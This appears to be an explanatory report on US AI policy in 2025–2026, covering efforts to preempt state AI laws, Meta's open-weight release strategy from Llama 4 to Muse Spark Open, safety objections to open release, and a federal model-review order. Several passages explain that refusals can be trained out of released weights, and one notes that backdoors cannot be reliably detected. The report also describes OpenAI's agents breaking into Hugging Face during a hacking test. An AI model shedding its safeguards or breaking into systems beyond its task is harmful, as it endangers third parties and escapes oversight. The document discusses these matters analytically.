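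On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a proposal to block state AI laws for ten years. Three weeks later, the White House suggested in the Plan that the government might restrict federal funds for states with "burdensome AI regulations" (quoted in Ropes & Gray's *Winning the Race*, 2025). Lawyers at Wilson Sonsini thought that the Federal Communications Commission might also challenge some state rules (*White House Releases America's AI Action Plan*).

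Trump went further in Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that he ordered the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Butler was right that an order cannot repeal a state law, but lawsuits and the loss of grants can still lead a state to change its law.

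This may have happened in Colorado. The state's AI Act of 2024 was meant to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker law based on notices to consumers. EPIC complained that the new law removed many safety and testing requirements. Federal pressure was probably not the only cause, since businesses had opposed the original act from the start and legislators had already delayed it.

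On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. Sequeira (2026) noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed its law. EPIC told the commission that it had no power to preempt state law. Courts would make the final decision, because a policy statement only sets out the commission's own view.

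The Justice Department also supported xAI against Minnesota (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). Minnesota had banned tools that turn pictures of people into realistic nude images, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. On September 4, 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited about three months to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The company appealed. xAI's argument rested on freedom of speech, so the ruling did not settle whether federal law displaces state AI rules.

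Only Congress could reliably give Meta the uniform rules it wanted. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill to preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill would also have required twice-yearly audits of leading developers. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer groups opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

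By November the leading bill was the FRONTIER Act, from the same two representatives. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate the businesses and people who use AI, and protect minors. On November 19 Trahan proposed changing the bill to make federal law a minimum that states could exceed. Congress had not passed the bill by the end of the month, and Democrats were due to take control of the House in January 2027. If they adopt Trahan's version, Meta could get a national AI law and still have to follow different rules in stricter states.

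## Safety objections and Meta's own release decisions

The word "safety" does not appear in Meta's submission, according to Newton's count in Platformer. Newton, whose boyfriend worked at Anthropic, found it just once in the submissions from OpenAI and Google, and in Anthropic's only in the name of the AI Safety Institute. The companies knew their audience, since a month earlier Vice President J.D. Vance had told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The count is therefore weak evidence of what Meta believed. A company could also discuss danger in other words, as Anthropic did when it treated biological weapons as a matter of national security. But Carvão and colleagues, who read Meta's submission closely, did not discuss the company among their safety advocates. Meta seems to have asked for the freedom to publish its models without addressing the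 main objection, that nobody can take a published model back.

### Why a release is hard to undo

Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and they often add filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. In a 2024 filing to the NTIA, Meta acknowledged a "risk/reward tradeoff" in releasing AI and said that it cannot patch a released model if a user removes these safeguards. Meta also pointed to Llama Guard, a filter that it gives away. Llama Guard helps businesses that want a well-behaved product, but it is a separate program, so someone who wants a dangerous product can leave it out. The refusals are part of the model itself, but anyone who has the weights can train it further until it stops refusing, usually for a tiny fraction of the original training cost.

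The developer also cannot see what people do with a downloaded model. This mattered less when the largest models needed rented data-centre machines, because the company renting them out might notice abuse. Meta's largest open model of 2026, Muse Spark Open, has 816 billion weights but uses only 42 billion of them, about 5%, for each token. AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026) cites Apple's figure of more than 36 tokens a second on four Macs, which is faster than most people read.

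Testing before release is therefore the developer's last chance to act on what it learns about a model. Other people can still protect themselves afterwards, for example by patching software or screening orders for synthetic DNA, but they need time and may not know what to prepare for. An open model also needs a harder test than a closed one, because the developer has to find out what the model can do after someone has removed its refusals and trained it for a harmful task. Even a careful test may miss some capabilities, because people keep finding ways to make the same weights more capable.

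### Where critics would draw the line

Newton was criticising this submission, but most critics of open release were not responding to it, because it became public only in late April 2025. Anthropic and the Institute for Progress wrote to the White House at the same time as Meta. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, had criticised Meta's release policy in November 2024, after the Reuters report on Chinese military research using Llama.

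Anthropic's evidence was a test in which R1 answered most of the company's questions about biological weapons. In the passage Platformer quotes, Anthropic also conceded that DeepSeek did not itself demonstrate capabilities directly relevant to national security. The test showed that R1 was willing to answer, but a model can answer such questions without adding anything to what a library holds. Willingness also matters less for an open model, because users can train the refusals away. Anthropic was worried about later models, and it wanted the government to be able to quickly evaluate any model, foreign or American, that reached the open internet. If officials test a model after its release, they learn what to prepare for, but it is too late to withhold the weights. The White House included some of this in the Action Plan. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed the Plan's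 emphasis on safety testing and said that strict export controls and transparency standards were still needed.

The Foundation for American Innovation was not very worried about the Llama models of 2024. It noted that a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V2.5, already rivalled a mid-sized Llama 3 on most benchmarks, so the Chinese military gained little from Llama. It worried that Meta would keep publishing stronger models, including some with powerful "dual-use" abilities, useful for both civilian and military purposes. It called this "a grave mistake" that would let China catch up overnight, whatever the United States did about chips.

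Parts of the foundation's argument have not held up. It expected chip controls to widen the American lead, but R1 appeared two months later, and by late 2026 the best Chinese open models were only months behind. It also took Meta's lobbying against the ENFORCE Act as a tacit admission that the company meant to publish dangerous models, although a company can oppose a broad law for other reasons. Its main point still holds, which is that the little harm Llama did in 2024 is very weak evidence of what a much stronger model would do.

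The Institute for Progress (2025) was the most favourable to open models. It wanted the government to support them with prizes and free hosting, except those with "highly offense-favored capabilities", which help attackers more than defenders, in fields such as cybersecurity and biotechnology. The exception is narrower than a general limit on powerful models, since a model that excelled at mathematics or law could still qualify for support. One of its proposed prizes would go to general-purpose models that are demonstrably hard to misuse even after release. This is a sensible target, but nobody can reliably show that a model meets it. The institute itself noted that there is no dependable way to detect a backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes a model misbehave when it receives a chosen signal.

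Meta had already accepted that some models are too dangerous to release. In February 2025, about six weeks before the submission, it issued its Frontier AI Framework, which covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta pledged not to release a model that would significantly help someone cause a catastrophe in one of these areas. If a model would uniquely enable such a catastrophe and Meta could not reduce the risk, it would stop developing the model. "Uniquely" means that the risk is judged against what people can already do by other means.

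The main disagreement was about who makes release decisions. Under its framework, Meta sets the thresholds, runs the tests and interprets the results. It had opposed giving the state part of this role. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta lobbied in 2024 against SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of very large models, and objected especially to the risk assessments the bill would have required before deployment. California's governor vetoed the bill.

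In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts gave Meta a D+ overall and a C- for its safety framework. Meta rose from sixth to fourth among the companies graded, and Anthropic had the highest overall grade, a C+. The institute campaigns for tighter regulation, and the grades are averages of personal judgements, so the exact marks deserve little weight, but two specific criticisms are more useful. The reviewers wanted Meta to make its thresholds measurable and to have someone audit its compliance. The institute also reported that Meta, like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had weakened or dropped a pledge to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold.

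### The case for release

Meta's oldest reply to safety objections, which it made to the NTIA in 2024, is that people should measure a model's risk against what is already available. This is the right way to judge a single release, but it works less well for a series of them, because each release raises the baseline for the next. If every developer may publish a model slightly more dangerous than the last, the public can end up with a very dangerous one even though no single release added much risk.

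In July 2026 Meta and 24 other organisations offered a fuller defence in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. They conceded that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But they argued that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability to find weaknesses and rehearse attacks. They also argued that outsiders cannot detect some failures in closed models, and that relying on a few suppliers creates single points of failure.

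By August more than 200 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon but not Anthropic, had signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The new signatures show how widely the industry opposed restrictions, but they are poor evidence that a company considers release safe. Signatories did not have to publish anything, and OpenAI and Google kept their best models closed.

An incident that same summer strongly supported Meta's argument about defenders. OpenAI's agents, which ran on a closed model, broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Reuters reported that Hugging Face had to defend itself with a Chinese open-weight model because closed models restrict cybersecurity work. The open model was useful because it would do work that closed models refused, but it would do the same work for a criminal.

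Criminals can misuse closed models too, for example through stolen or resold accounts. The developer can close such an account when it discovers the abuse, but it cannot withdraw an open model. Even if AI only helps criminals carry out familiar attacks, as in Meta's phishing example, those attacks do more damage when they cost less and reach more victims.

The strongest models raise a more serious problem. The Future of Life Institute describes how Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown software flaws in 2026 and wrote working attacks on them, in some cases for less than $50 a run. If Anthropic had published the weights immediately, attackers would have had them before software makers could fix the flaws. Keeping the weights closed gives software makers time for repairs, but it does not remove the danger permanently, since open models may reach the same level months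 later. This is a strong reason to delay releasing a model with new offensive abilities, but a much weaker reason to keep it closed once others have caught up.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the political argument in an August 2026 essay, "The Future is for Everyone". Reuters quoted him objecting to the idea that the only safe path is "an extreme concentration of power". The worry is reasonable, because a handful of companies that control the most capable systems could decide who uses them and for what. But the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation saw value in open models and objected to releasing a small number of dangerous ones. They did not propose concentrating power in this way. Publishing weights also does little to spread the ability to build the next model, which still requires very expensive chips. Meta was planning to spend up to $145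 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026.

### From Llama 4 to Muse Spark Open

In April 2025, weeks after the submission, Meta published the weights of two Llama 4 models and announced a larger one still in training. Developers were disappointed. On July 30, a week after the White House praised open models in the Action Plan, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

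The next important model was closed. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* presented it on April 8, 2026 as the first product of Meta Superintelligence Labs, the expensive research group Meta had formed the year before. Zuckerberg had given safety as his reason for being more selective, while Reuters attributed the change of strategy to the poor reception of Llama 4. Both could have played a part, but a company trying to earn back a large investment had an obvious reason to sell access to the model and keep the weights private.

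Meta returned to open release on August 10, 2026, with Muse Glimmer, a family of smaller models that can run on a personal computer with a single graphics card. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company trained them by distillation from Muse Spark.

Here the large model is the "teacher" and the small one the "student". Suppose a text begins "The capital of Australia is". Ordinary training gives the student one correct continuation, "Canberra". The teacher can give it a probability for every possible continuation, perhaps 90% for Canberra, 6% for Sydney and very little for "banana". The developer then adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. A common measure of the gap is the sum, over all possible continuations, of *p* log(*p*/*q*), where *p* is the teacher's probability and *q* the student's. The sum is zero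 when the two agree. The student learns more from each example because the teacher's probabilities also show which wrong answers are nearly right. In a simpler version, the student trains only on the teacher's written answers, which are usually all that an outsider can get from a closed model.

Distillation let Meta publish some of Muse Spark's ability while keeping the larger model private. It may also give developers some control over what they release, because they choose the training examples and can leave out dangerous subjects. The smaller model may still pick up some of that knowledge from other training material. Meta also had an interest in the rules on distillation. Zuckerberg asked for a change in American policy on it, and the July letter defended it as a normal technique but accepted that companies have legitimate complaints about unlawful copying from closed models.

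Meta said it was opening models again because AI should not belong to a few companies and American open models should be the best in the world. Outsiders gave commercial reasons. Nolan suggested that Meta wanted to regain momentum after its models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, to reassure investors, and to have a political argument for government support. Reuters pointed to demand from businesses worried about their AI bills. These explanations are compatible with Meta's, because a company can sincerely prefer a policy that also benefits it. A company that trails its competitors also loses less by giving a model away.

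Meta also promised in August 2026 to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. It did so on October 15, three days after releasing a stronger model, Muse Wonder, whose weights it did not publish at the same time. The open version is called Muse Spark Open, and PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that it is the same model under a new name. AiSeek counts it as the second open-weight model in the Muse series, after Glimmer, and reports Meta's statement that it is less capable than Muse Wonder. It also comes with licence conditions. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta limited its claim to American models and so avoided a comparison with Chinese ones.

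Keeping the best model closed and opening the previous one makes commercial sense, because customers who want the best still have to pay for it. It also answers part of the safety objection. Meta can watch how people use and abuse a model for some months before irreversibly releasing its weights, and by then the model adds less to what is already available. This practice is more cautious than the submission suggests, but Meta can abandon it at any time, and it does not guarantee that the older model is safe.

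Zuckerberg did offer one new safeguard, saying that Meta's independent directors would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models. This would make the criteria somewhat more independent of the executives who want to launch a product. As Reuters describes it, the directors would approve the criteria but not each release, and Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes that elect them.

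### The review order of June 2026

The US government set up its own voluntary check on new models in 2026, in an order that did not mention open weights. On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). He told officials to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and to set a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency would designate a model a "covered frontier model". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before they released the model to other trusted partners. The order ruled out using these provisions to require a licence or approval to release a model.

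Officials showed companies the framework for implementing the order at the White House on August 4 but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing people briefed at the meetings, that the framework defined a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It excluded open models and stated that nothing in it restricted them after release. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that Meta attended and that the companies present agreed to the arrangement. Muse Wonder could fall under the framework if officials considered it advanced enough, but Axios found no clear definition of "state-of-the-art".

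The exemption gave Meta much of the freedom it had asked for, but it is hard to defend on safety grounds, because review before release matters most for a model that nobody can recall. The order's timetable does not suit open release either, because it depends on trusted partners getting a model before everyone else, and published weights reach everyone on the same day. A developer could still publish in two stages, as Meta did when it sold access to Muse Spark 1.2 before releasing the weights. The government could then examine the model while it was still closed.

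One argument for the exemption is that a voluntary American scheme cannot reach Chinese developers. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two leading Chinese open models. He was right, but this limit on the framework doesn't justify leaving out American companies that might volunteer, since a review of at most 30 days would be a small burden. A stronger argument is that the best open models were behind the best closed ones, so a framework limited to the state of the art would have missed most of them anyway. That would change if an American company published a state-of-the-art model.

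*SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that administration officials told the companies at the August meeting that they were considering whether to include open-weight models in the framework. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the public did not know which models it covered.
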